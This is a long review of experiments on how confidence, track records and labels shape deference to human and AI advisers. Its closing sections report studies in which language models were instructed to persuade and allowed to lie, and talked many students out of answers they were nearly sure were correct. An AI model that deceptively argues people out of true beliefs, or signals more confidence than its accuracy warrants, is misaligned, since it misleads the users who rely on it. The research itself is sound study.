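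Teams tended to do worse when their worst player was more confident than their best. This was the case in 227 teams, 37% of which ended up further from the true location than their members' solo guesses had been on average, compared with 26% of the other teams. Most of the 227 still did at least as well as their average member, so teams often corrected the error in the chat.

More confident players also introduced more ideas in the chat, such as "alps" or "arid", although they did not write noticeably more words. Their teammates were no more likely to take up any one of these ideas than anyone else's, so confident players may have gained influence partly by offering more ideas. From word choice alone, a statistical model could pick the more confident of two equally correct teammates only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Surprisingly, "might" and "probably" were more typical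 of the confident players.

### How sure the listener is

A confident speaker has less effect on a listener who is already sure. Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, used the judge-adviser method to measure this. In one experiment, 203 Americans estimated how many animals were in a picture. In another, 213 predicted each party's share of the vote in various states in the 2020 presidential election. Participants in both experiments rated their own confidence, saw another participant's estimate and confidence, and then answered again. Nobody learned how accurate they or the others had been until the end.

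On average, people moved 37% of the way towards the other person's estimate in the animal task and 30% in the election task. In the animal task, people who were unsure themselves moved 12 percentage points further when the other person was confident than when the other person was unsure, while people who were confident moved only 5 points further. The pattern was similar but weaker in the election task, where the increases were 8 and 5 points.

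Even an unsure person facing a confident peer did not usually give in. On average, they gave the peer's estimate a weight of 0.50 for animals and 0.37 for votes. Participants copied the other person's estimate outright in only 8 or 9% of all answers, and a small group did most of the copying. Confidence clearly increased a person's influence, but mostly by giving their estimate more weight in a compromise.

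### Teams that learn who was right

Players in these tasks had little chance to learn whom to trust. Askarisichani, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks*, gave 31 teams of four more chance to learn this over 45 multiple-choice trivia questions. For each question, members answered alone, saw one another's answers, discussed them by chat and agreed on a team answer, then immediately saw the correct answer. After every five questions, each member divided 100 chips among all four members, including herself, to show how much each had influenced her own final answers.

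By the end, members who had answered more questions correctly on their own received more chips from their teammates (a correlation of 0.35). So did members who gave themselves more chips, which the researchers treat as a measure of confidence (0.22). Accuracy alone accounts for about 12% of the differences in influence between people, and self-assigned chips for about 5% (the squares of the correlations). In roughly three-quarters of the teams, everyone eventually named the same person as the most influential.

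The members of one team answered 70%, 58%, 49% and 36% of the questions correctly. With four options per question, and if wrong answers fall evenly on the other three, the log-odds weight becomes ln(3p/(1 − p)). Ideal weights would then give these members about 39, 29, 21 and 11 chips, so the best member would get 28 more than the worst. Across all the teams, however, the researchers' regression implies that a 34-point difference in accuracy brought only about seven more chips from each teammate. The true figure may be larger, because 45 questions measure ability imperfectly and members may have been strong in different subjects. Still, these teams seem to have been better at ranking their members than at weighting them.

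Weaker members spread their chips more evenly, and Askarisichani and colleagues conclude that these members were less able to recognise experts. But the screen showed the right answer after every question, so a weak member could track who was right without knowing any history or science. Inattention or a wish to protect their self-esteem would explain the pattern better than an inability to judge the answers. Part of the pattern may also come from the measure, which includes the chips people gave themselves. A strong member who keeps 40 chips is scored as good at distinguishing experts even if she divides the rest equally among her teammates.

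The chips record what people believed had influenced them, which may differ from what actually influenced them. They are also weak evidence of how confident anyone sounded, since teammates never saw the chips. The researchers expect confidence to matter more when a team gets no feedback or when a question has no right answer.

### Equality bias

In 2015, Mahmoodi and colleagues measured how much weight people give to the opinion of a partner who is better or worse than they are. Pairs in Denmark, Iran and China made visual judgements together, and the researchers compared the weight each person gave the partner's opinion with the weight that would have made the pair most accurate. In all three countries, people gave the two opinions nearly equal weight regardless of how much their abilities differed, so the better partner relied too much on the other's opinion and the weaker partner too little.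 They did so even when they received explicit feedback about the difference or could earn money by being more accurate as a pair.

Courtesy is one plausible cause, since it is awkward to tell a partner that her opinion counts for less. People may also want to share the blame for mistakes. But *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) found a similar insensitivity to ability when people took advice from advisers they knew were artificial. The 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven such advisers. The researchers based each adviser on the participant's own record. For example, one was right 20 percentage points more often than the participant and another 20 points less often, while others matched the participant's accuracy but sounded more or less sure.

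The advisers were as accurate as the participants on average, so an average weight of 0.5 would have been sensible, but participants gave them only 0.36. Mahmoodi's pairs came close to equal weighting, perhaps because they had to agree on a joint answer, while these participants kept the final say. In both cases, people adjusted too little for ability. In Zonca and colleagues' regression, an adviser who was 20 points more accurate than the participant gained about 0.06 in weight, when the ideal gain was about 0.17. An adviser whose average confidence was 20 points higher also gained about 0.06.

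The shortfall hurt performance when the advice was good. People with the most accurate adviser improved by 16 points but finished 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better to copy it every time. They knew this adviser was better than they were but underestimated by how much.

In a second experiment, the researchers therefore showed people their own accuracy and the adviser's before each block of trials, along with how well each one's confidence had tracked accuracy. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.35 and overall came no closer to using it ideally. They did respond somewhat better on trials where the adviser was more confident than they were. So not knowing who is more accurate can explain only part of the problem.

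### Following the confident while treating partners as equals

These findings are more compatible than they first appear. If two inspectors give each other's confidence equal weight and always go with whoever is surer, the more confident inspector will win each disagreement. Across a whole day of decisions, though, both inspectors' confidence will have counted equally, even if one inspector is much more accurate. Partners in the weighted confidence sharing model follow this rule, adding their confidences without correcting for ability. The rule works well as long as the weaker partner is also less sure, and Pulford and colleagues designed their experiments so that this was usually true.

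The effect of a slight advantage in weight also depends on the kind of answer. It is enough to win the disagreement when a pair must choose between two shapes, but when people estimate a number, it only moves the answer slightly past the midpoint between their estimates. The partner who prevails in 86% of choices and the peer who gets a weight of 0.50 may therefore be respected about equally.

**Demonstrable answers.** Influence follows ability more closely when members can show why they are right. *Expertise in Group Problem-Solving* (Bonner, 2000) studied groups of three working on puzzles in which letters stand for numbers. Their decisions suggested that the best member had about half of the total influence, twice as much as each of the others. The groups did as well as the best of three people working separately. Some groups were told beforehand how well each member had done alone, but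 the groups that weren't told also judged their members' ability well, apparently because they could tell from the work itself who was good at it. *The effects of member expertise on group decision-making and performance* (Bonner, Baumann and Dalal, 2002) examined the same question.

Discussion helps because arguing exposes the evidence behind an opinion. According to the review by Bang and Frith, a well-argued opinion generally sways people more than one merely stated with confidence. Two people comparing the sizes of shapes have almost no arguments to offer, so they have to rely mostly on how confident each other sounds.

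**Feedback.** Performance scores help most when the work itself does not reveal who is good at it. *The Influence of Emergent Expertise on Group Decision Processes* (Tajeddin, Safayeni and colleagues, 2011) gave groups a task whose answers they could not readily verify. When members knew how well they had performed, they gradually formed a view of who the expert was, and influence within the group shifted as that view formed. Askarisichani's teams, who also saw their results, changed in a similar way. Mahmoodi's pairs and Zonca's participants had feedback too, but they still gave too little weight to differences in ability. Feedback seems to help people learn who is better more than it helps them use that knowledge.

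Performance feedback can do harm if the group has no freedom to act on it. In *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?*, Coll, Bain and colleagues (2024) gave some groups performance feedback and then put the worst member in charge of the decision. These groups suffered in a way that groups with the worst member in charge but no feedback did not. Accurate feedback helped people identify the expert, but people who knew that power and ability were mismatched thought the arrangement less fair and expected less success.

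**The size of the gap.** Averaging two people's estimates improves on the better person's estimate only if the two are close enough in accuracy, and adding their confidences has a similar limit. Suppose two colleagues independently estimate the hours a repair will take, and neither is consistently too high or too low. If each is typically off by 10 hours, their average is typically off by about 7. If one is off by 10 and the other by 17, the average is off by about 10, so the better colleague gains nothing from averaging. If the weaker colleague is off by 30, the average is off by about 16, which is worse than the better colleague's own estimate.

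People who cannot tell how much they differ in skill may reasonably start by treating each other as equals. A large gap is easier to notice, which may be why the best players in the geography game gained influence as their lead over the worst players grew. But people keep treating each other nearly as equals even after they have seen evidence of a gap.

### When overconfidence comes to light

When a group learns the right answers, its members also learn who was confident but wrong. If overconfident people then lost their influence, the confidence heuristic would mislead groups less over time. Some evidence suggests they do lose influence. In research that Pulford and colleagues review, people choosing stock-market advisers tend to prefer overconfident ones, but feedback that exposes the overconfidence can make those advisers less persuasive.

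*A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) found that overconfident people gained higher status in both short-lived and longer-term groups. In most of those settings, others were unlikely to discover group members' real ability. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) found that overconfident people still had higher status when others did discover it. However, status is a person's general standing in the group, so colleagues may stop relying on someone's answers without that person losing status.

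How people express their confidence helps explain the mixed results. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2018), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had participants rate candidates to be their partner on a task. Some participants read text messages in which the candidates said how confident they were. These participants preferred the confident candidates at first, but ranked them lower after learning that confident and cautious candidates had both performed badly. Other participants watched videos in which the confident candidates spoke loudly and calmly and kept eye contact, while the others seemed anxious and distracted. These participants still preferred the confident candidates after learning that everyone had scored poorly.

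A likely reason is that test scores can disprove a claim such as "I'm sure I got nearly all of them right", but they can't disprove a calm voice. A confident manner keeps its appeal even though, by the signalling argument, listeners have less reason to trust it than a confident statement, because the speaker faces a smaller penalty for being wrong.

### Strangers, short tasks and small stakes

Most of these experiments ran for an hour or two with students or online participants who had little to lose. In the experiment with suspects' photographs, participants earned £7.44 on average. Nobody risked a promotion by disagreeing or had to work with an offended partner the next day. Participants usually had no ranks either, so the experiments provide much more evidence about the effects of confidence and skill than about the effect of a job title.

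Familiarity may matter less than expected. Some of the partners in the photograph experiment were friends or couples, and Pulford and colleagues found no significant link between how close partners were and who prevailed. But with only 28 pairs, they could have missed a modest effect. Years of shared work could also have effects that friendship alone does not, because colleagues see each other succeed and fail at particular kinds of task.

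Experiments make learning easier by giving quick, clear feedback. Members of the trivia teams saw 45 correct answers in a single session, each within moments of their own attempt. Working teams seldom get such feedback. If people treat unequal partners too equally even with prompt, exact scores, there is little reason to expect them to do better with slower, vaguer feedback. They may also rely more on confidence when feedback is poor.

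The tasks also simplify expertise. A person who sees moving dots more clearly than her partner is better on nearly every trial, so one fixed weight for each person's opinion is enough. At work, expertise varies by topic. Team members could have equal influence over a month and still defer well if each led on the questions she knew best. To distinguish this from equality bias, researchers would have to measure each member's influence on each question and what she knew before the discussion.

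## Experiments on the labels and confidence displays of an AI adviser

To study the effect of the label "AI", experimenters give everyone the same advice but tell some people in writing that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI. They study other descriptions of an adviser the same way, and can also vary a display of confidence or the length of an explanation. This method isolates a single signal much better than a conversation between two people can, but only because the adviser never replies.

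### Aversion and appreciation

Early findings on the AI label seemed contradictory. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred to rely on a human, even though the algorithm was more accurate on average. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation, a preference for algorithmic advice over human advice. They found it in low-stakes tasks with numerical answers, such as estimating someone's weight from a photograph or predicting a song's popularity.

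Part of the difference comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that people in the aversion experiments chose only once whether to hand the task over, and never learned how that choice affected their results. They had seen the algorithm's errors but not how their own would compare. A planner who sees that a program's estimates are off by 10 hours on average may reasonably think less of it, without realising that her own are off by 15.

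People who can accept or reject advice case by case show no such general aversion. According to Steyvers and Kumar, they rely on an AI more when they are unsure, when it expresses confidence and when it has performed well, and they come close to the best possible strategy. Even without feedback, they can judge an AI by how often it is right on questions where they are sure of the answer. Participants in the study by Zonca and colleagues did less well, adjusting only about a third as much as they should have for a more accurate artificial adviser.

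Whether people prefer a human or an AI adviser also depends on the task. In one experiment that Baines and colleagues review, people preferred a human adviser for naming the emotion on a face in a photograph and an AI adviser for addition and subtraction. People also tend to prefer humans when the stakes are high, especially in moral decisions. Baines and colleagues add that how an experimenter introduces an AI affects how competent it seems, which may explain some of the conflicting results.

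They also report that people hold past mistakes against AI advisers more than against human ones. Someone without prejudice could do the same. Suppose a person thinks a program is equally likely to be excellent (right 99% of the time) or mediocre (70%), and a colleague is equally likely to be good (85%) or mediocre (70%). After one mistake by each, the chance that the program is excellent falls from 50% to 3%, while the chance that the colleague is good falls only to 33%. High expectations make people defer to a machine at first, then abandon it quickly once it makes mistakes.

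### A wrong score from a colleague or an AI

Many of these experiments asked laypeople to make unfamiliar judgements, but *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested professionals on a task from their own job. It showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were right, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed score was too harsh. Others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2, so the proposed score was too lenient. Each teacher then gave a score.

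A teacher who left the harsh score unchanged would end up 3 points from the fair one. On average, teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the harsh score ended up 1.38 points away, and those who thought an AI had proposed it ended up 1.58 points away, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age, subject and region, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair score by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

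Under both labels, teachers left an error much larger than the effect of the label. They could work out the fair score by counting the right answers, but on average they corrected only about half of the error when the proposed score was too harsh. Some may have given certain answers more weight than others, but the proposed score of 5 probably also acted as an anchor, a starting number from which people adjust too little.

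The teachers were, on average, somewhat unwilling to let an AI grade (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5), so they did not defer out of enthusiasm for AI grading. The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt at ease with technology, although the differences between these groups and the rest were uncertain. Someone might well choose such teachers to check an AI's work.

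Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh score stand when they saw the AI as able and responsible, but their evidence is weak. They asked about the grader only after the teachers had given their own scores, so the answers may be justifications of those scores. Teachers also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient case, which is hard to reconcile with deferring to it because it seemed more able. Another explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that teachers may expect machines to be strict and colleagues to be kind, so a harsh score from an AI would look less like a mistake.

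### Track records and a second opinion

If a label works by suggesting competence, information about actual competence should matter more. Smith and van Wagoner tested this in *Navigating AI Convergence in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teams*, using four experiments with about 1,100 people. In the first two, participants played a security officer comparing the face of someone at the door with a photograph on file. They made a first decision, learned whether a facial recognition system classified the pair as a match, and decided again. Half saw only the system's verdict, while the other half also saw bar charts of its accuracy, which differed for Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

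The charts made no significant difference to how often people ended up agreeing with the system. They also made no significant difference in the two later experiments, one of which showed an AI's past hiring recommendations by group instead of its accuracy. But agreement was slightly lower with the charts in all four estimates. Combined, the estimates suggest that the charts lowered the odds of agreement by about 14% (95% interval roughly 3% to 24%). That would be a drop of about two percentage points in the first experiment, where people agreed with the system 83% of the time.

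This average could hide sensible behaviour, because a participant who relied on the system more for faces it recognised well and less for others might agree with it as often overall as before. Agreement is also an imprecise measure of deference, because it includes cases where the person had already made the same decision as the system.

The third experiment added a colleague, Sam Smith, who agreed with the AI on half of the 16 pairs of faces. In the fourth, 259 people with hiring experience decided which of eight applicants to interview for a software job, with advice from Sam and a CV-screening AI. Sam's agreement had a large effect. The correlations that Smith and van Wagoner report imply the following rates.

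| Task | Agreed with the AI when Sam did too | Agreed with the AI when Sam did not |
|---|---|---|
| Matching faces | 87% | 49% |
| Choosing applicants | 78% | 50% |

These were yes-or-no decisions, so anyone who went against the AI when the two advisers disagreed was siding with Sam. The even split suggests that people gave the AI and the human colleague about the same weight. Under the log-odds rule, two independent advisers who seem equally accurate should get equal weight, so when they disagree, their opinions cancel out and the person's own judgement decides. In a real office, though, the advisers might not be independent, because Sam could be repeating the AI's answer.

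Half of the participants in each experiment could choose whether to see the advice. In the first two experiments, they declined it about three times out of ten and so agreed with the AI less often overall. Smith and van Wagoner emphasise that people who chose to see the advice agreed with it more than people who had no choice. However, people tend to ask for advice when they are unsure, which is also when they follow it more readily, so the choice itself may not have made them more receptive. In the hiring experiment, having the choice lowered agreement even after the researchers adjusted for whether participants had seen the advice.

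### The confidence people read into machines

The face-matching system gave only a verdict, but people form an impression of an adviser's confidence even from an answer alone. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) measured that impression in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In their first experiment, 113 people watched another agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then guessed how confident the agent was, from 0 to 100. They believed the agent was a person in some blocks of trials and a robot in others. The researchers generated the choices and response times in the same way for both, so the two were equally accurate and quick.

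People nevertheless thought the robot was more confident. Colombatto and Fleming repeated the comparison with other descriptions and tasks, and found these average guesses.

| What people watched | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern, with human-like response times | 54 | 46 |
| Finding the pattern, with fast and regular responses | 64 | 52 |
| The same, but with the label "computer algorithm" and no picture of a robot | 57 | 48 |
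| Judging which of two countries has more people | 63 | 59 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

In the pattern and population tasks, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed as people watched the agents make mistakes. The experiment on emotions resembles older findings on algorithm aversion and appreciation, because the machine lost its advantage when the task called for a skill that people tend to doubt machines have.

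People also guessed that an agent was more confident when it answered quickly. This is reasonable for a person, who usually slows down when in doubt, but a program's speed may depend on its hardware and design rather than on how uncertain its answer is.

To test whether beliefs about accuracy cause the difference, the researchers had 57 people watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both algorithms then performed the same task with 65% accuracy, and people no longer learned which answers were right. People still guessed that the algorithm that had done better earlier was more confident (59 against 55), so beliefs about accuracy affect how confident a machine seems.

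Beliefs about accuracy may not fully explain why people guess that machines are more confident than humans. A 25-percentage-point difference in observed accuracy between two algorithms changed guesses about their confidence by less than 4 points, whereas the difference between a machine and a person changed them by about 9 to 12 points in the same kind of task. People may imagine a far larger gap in ability between machines and humans than the one between these algorithms. They may also expect machines to be confident whatever their skill. Colombatto and Fleming think both explanations probably play a part.

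In another of the experiments, 52 people looked for the pattern themselves, then saw an adviser's choice and could change their answer. The advice differed from their first choice in 36% of trials, and they switched in about 30% of those. The odds of switching were about four times as high when they thought the advice came from an algorithm rather than another participant. The advisers were equally accurate, so people had no good reason to prefer either. This fits the idea that seeming confident gives a machine influence, but the researchers did not ask these participants how confident either adviser seemed. The participants may have followed the algorithm because they thought it was more often right.

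### When the AI displays its confidence

Some systems show a confidence figure with each prediction. A well-calibrated figure can help people decide when to follow the advice, but it can also change how confident they are in their own judgments. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 Americans to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%. On their own, participants were right 64% of the time.

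While working with the AI, participants' confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer after the AI had gone. Some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, so the AI did not simply raise everyone's confidence. Li and colleagues detected no difference between an AI that advised, one that acted as an equal partner and one that made the decisions while the participant watched. Immediate feedback on the right answers weakened this shift. With feedback, participants' confidence was no longer detectably closer to the AI's in the last stage than in the first.

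Between people, such confidence matching is mutual and suits partners of equal ability. Here the AI's confidence did not adjust to the participants', and the AI was considerably more accurate than they were. Someone who is right 64% of the time and adopts the confidence of a source that is right 80% of the time becomes overconfident. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made their calibration worse. More accurate participants were slightly more confident at first (a correlation of 0.17), but this link was no longer detectable once the AI was involved.

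This can hurt a team that lets its more confident member decide. For example, a person and an AI with these accuracies might answer yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. If the person is always 70% sure and the AI always displays 80% confidence, the pair uses the AI's answer whenever they disagree and is right 80% of the time. If the person's confidence drifts up to 80% and the pair settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair's accuracy falls to 72%.

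Li and colleagues showed every participant an AI with the same average confidence, and no group made all 120 predictions without an AI. Participants might therefore have drifted towards 80% for another reason, such as growing used to the task. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues varied the AI's confidence. They had 20 people play a strategy game about sharing out limited resources among cities in a pandemic. Each person played with one of two AIs that made identical choices, but one reported confidence 10 percentage points higher.

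Players with the overconfident AI gradually became more confident. The AI's confidence had no apparent effect on the quality of their decisions or the team's, though 20 players are too few to rule one out. Designers could conceivably use this influence deliberately, such as by giving an overconfident user a more cautious AI.

In a second experiment with 20 other players, Nijjar and colleagues introduced an AI that imitated the average player from the first game. Players trusted it more than an AI that was more confident when its choices were better (median ratings of 75% and 65%), but teams with the imitator performed worse. The team always adopted the choice made with the most confidence, but neither the players nor the imitator was more confident about better choices.

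### Long explanations and hedged answers

Chatbots usually display no confidence figure, so readers have to infer one from the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 Americans questions along with answers and explanations from a language model (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o), and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also calculated each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to an answer, which the readers could not see.

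Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models were right. The models' internal probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the readers did, so the explanations did not convey useful information about which answers to doubt. In an illustration from the paper, a model gives its answer a probability of 0.46, while the reader gives it 0.95.

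Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Readers may be treating a detailed explanation as evidence of knowledge, a habit that works better with people. Someone who knows nothing about pumps will struggle to write a page on how to repair one, but a language model can write that page almost as easily when its answer is wrong as when it is right.

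In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations at three levels of certainty and three lengths. When explanations were hedged for answers with low internal confidence and assured for answers with high confidence, readers judged the models' accuracy better and were better at spotting wrong answers. Hedging every answer equally would not have helped readers spot the wrong ones.

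How much people overestimate a model's accuracy depends on which questions they see. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many doubtful answers, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions. Someone used to asking a chatbot easier questions could overestimate its accuracy here even if their general impression of it were fair. Newer models are also more accurate than the ones tested. The effect of explanation length is less open to this objection, because it appeared when the same kinds of question came with shorter and longer explanations.

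### Following too little and checking too little

If an AI is much more accurate than its user, almost any increase in deference will help the user. It is harder to achieve what researchers call complementarity, where the person and the AI together perform better than either does alone. Steyvers and Kumar report that some experiments have achieved it, while in others the AI would have done better by itself. Smith and van Wagoner cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone to argue that whether people and AI gain from working together depends on the context.

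Complementarity is possible only if the person is right in some cases where the AI is wrong. If a person who is right 64% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time make independent errors, at least one of them is right on about 93% of questions, so someone who always knew whom to believe could be right that often. But if the person is right only on questions the AI also answers correctly, no way of combining their answers can beat 80%.

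The person must also recognise when the AI is wrong, and a confident display can make that harder. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight and also made less effort when the AI was confident. It attributes the underuse largely to people's overconfidence in their own information. A fact-checker can therefore undervalue a confident AI's prediction and still look for less evidence of her own because of it. Without that evidence, she can add little to the AI's answer.

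### What fixed advice leaves out

In nearly all of these experiments, people received a verdict or a finished piece of text and could only accept or reject it. A user in conversation can ask where a number came from, request a shorter answer or mention a fact that the assistant lacked. In the pumping-station example, the newest colleague could tell the assistant that she has repaired this make of pump before. Some errors can be found only by asking such questions, so people may catch more errors in conversation than when they read fixed advice. They may also catch fewer, because an assistant that can answer each objection has more chances to talk them out of a correct belief.

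Conversation also makes an assistant's confidence harder to interpret. Fixed advice does not depend on what the participant has said, but if a user first tells an assistant that the job should take 100 hours, its answer may be based partly on that figure. The assistant's agreement then gives the user's estimate less independent support than it seems to, however confident the wording.

The advisers were also unfamiliar to participants. Colombatto and Fleming describe theirs in generic terms, such as "a computer algorithm", whereas many users now know an assistant by name and have used it for months. That experience might correct inflated expectations, as the narrowing gap in Colombatto and Fleming's experiments suggests, or strengthen a habit of not checking. Steyvers and Kumar noted in 2023 that researchers knew little about how beliefs about an AI change over long periods, and half-hour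 experiments cannot measure those changes.

Experimenters also choose how accurate the adviser is, which largely determines whether a preference for machines does harm. Participants who favoured an algorithm as accurate as a human adviser lost nothing on average. At work, though, an AI assistant may be better than a colleague on one question and worse on the next in the same conversation, while answering both in the same tone.

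## Experiments in which an AI argues its case

An AI assistant's influence in conversation has two possible explanations. People may defer to it because it seems to know what it is talking about, or it may persuade them by offering more reasons than a person would and wording them better.

Whether people defer to an AI assistant or respond to its reasons matters at work, because they can check a reason and use it again in the next decision, which they can't do with an air of expertise. If people mostly defer, an answer without reasons should persuade them almost as well as one with reasons, and the assistant's reputation should matter a great deal. If they respond to reasons, the assistant's influence should grow with the number and quality of those reasons, and false conclusions should be harder to defend.

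### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how people learn whether to believe an AI adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It falls, because the rock displaces its weight in water while it is in the canoe but only its volume once it sinks. In a trial run, 19% of students got this right.

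Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, which was the test, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to persuade and allowed to lie. Participants knew only that "an advisor" might not always be correct.

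In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. On a test question they had been unsure about, they switched to the adviser's answer 95% of the time if the adviser had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference. They switched 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, respectively.

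The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and gave the adviser a much harder task. The adviser had to talk each student out of the correct answer they were most sure of, so every switch was over-reliance. Students' average confidence in these answers was 95%. Half of the groups had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that presented a wrong answer as correct. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer.

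| Adviser's record and feedback | After a conversation | After a bare hint |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four still persuaded about half of the students to abandon an answer they had been almost certain of. The bad adviser persuaded more students than the good one did (48% against 38%), but with about 50 students in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

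Feedback protected students from the bad adviser but made them more vulnerable to the good one, which misled 67% of them with feedback and 38% without it. It was reasonable to trust an adviser that had been right four times out of four, but that trust left students less prepared for its first mistake.

Students also made too little use of bad records. Under the log-odds rule, an answer from an adviser that is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite answer. Despite the adviser's four errors, students in the first experiment followed it 61% of the time, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Four errors are too few to be sure that an adviser is usually wrong, but they hardly justify following it that often.

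### Why people learned so little without feedback

Students did notice some false arguments. In the first conversation of the second experiment, they accepted 88% of the adviser's arguments for true answers that they had initially rejected, but only 54% of its arguments for false ones. Yet they did not carry this doubt over to the test question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

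The design also removed a useful clue to an adviser's accuracy. Steyvers and Kumar noted that people who get no feedback can still judge an AI by its answers to questions they are sure about. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student was confidently right about two and confidently wrong about the other two. An adviser that was always right therefore contradicted the student's confident answers as often as one that was always wrong. Outside the laboratory, people's confident answers are probably right more than half the time, so people may learn somewhat more from this clue than these students could.

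Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that people became warier of an AI over the course of a quiz. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. They chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the one a person argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, mainly because quiz takers increasingly resisted its false arguments. After staying confident of a right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude less often (60% of the time instead of 73%), but resisting a human persuader in the same way didn't make them less likely to follow that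 person afterwards.

Unlike the students in the other study, quiz takers earned money for right answers, so they may have paid more attention to mistakes. Either way, people seem to start with high trust in an AI adviser and then lose it, as Jones and colleagues conclude. A good record may still help a little. In their fourth experiment, a model with a perfect record became more persuasive, rising from 74% to 90%, as suggested by a fairer comparison than the one they had planned.

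### Bare hints and human advisers

A student who follows a bare hint is probably deferring, since the hint gives no reasons. Without feedback, hints changed 16% to 19% of the confident answers in the third experiment, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Conversations changed at least twice as many as hints did. This suggests that deference to a bare answer accounts for some of the adviser's influence but not most of it. The comparison may slightly understate the effect of hints, though, because the instructions said they came from "an experimental AI assistant", which may have made students less willing to follow them.

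A good record increased the influence of both hints and conversations, and Jones and colleagues found no clear difference between the two increases. The simplest interpretation is that an adviser gains some influence from its record and a separate amount from what it says.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Across all five conversations, the 263 decision-makers finally chose the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser argued for the answer the decision-maker already preferred. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with the decision-maker, the rates were 83% for the model and 50% for the human adviser.

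These human advisers were not experts. About half the time they had to argue against the answer they had originally given, and their messages were a quarter as long as the model's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements (one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall) in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model.

All decision-makers got feedback, but a good record clearly helped only GPT-5. On the test question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Past accuracy alone therefore doesn't seem to explain whom people deferred to. Jones and colleagues suspect that human advisers got less credit for their right answers because their explanations were weak, but people may also expect a machine to perform more consistently.

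Believing that the adviser was an AI did not seem to matter much. Among people with a human adviser, 53% thought they had been talking to an AI, and the adviser persuaded people about as often whether or not they thought so (51% and 47%). But people formed these beliefs themselves, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned the label at random.

### How much the truth helps

If people weigh reasons, true answers should be easier to defend. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments and found that models persuaded 81% of people when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The gap grew with how confident people were beforehand, from about 1 percentage point for someone who was 50% confident to about 17 points for someone who was 90% confident.

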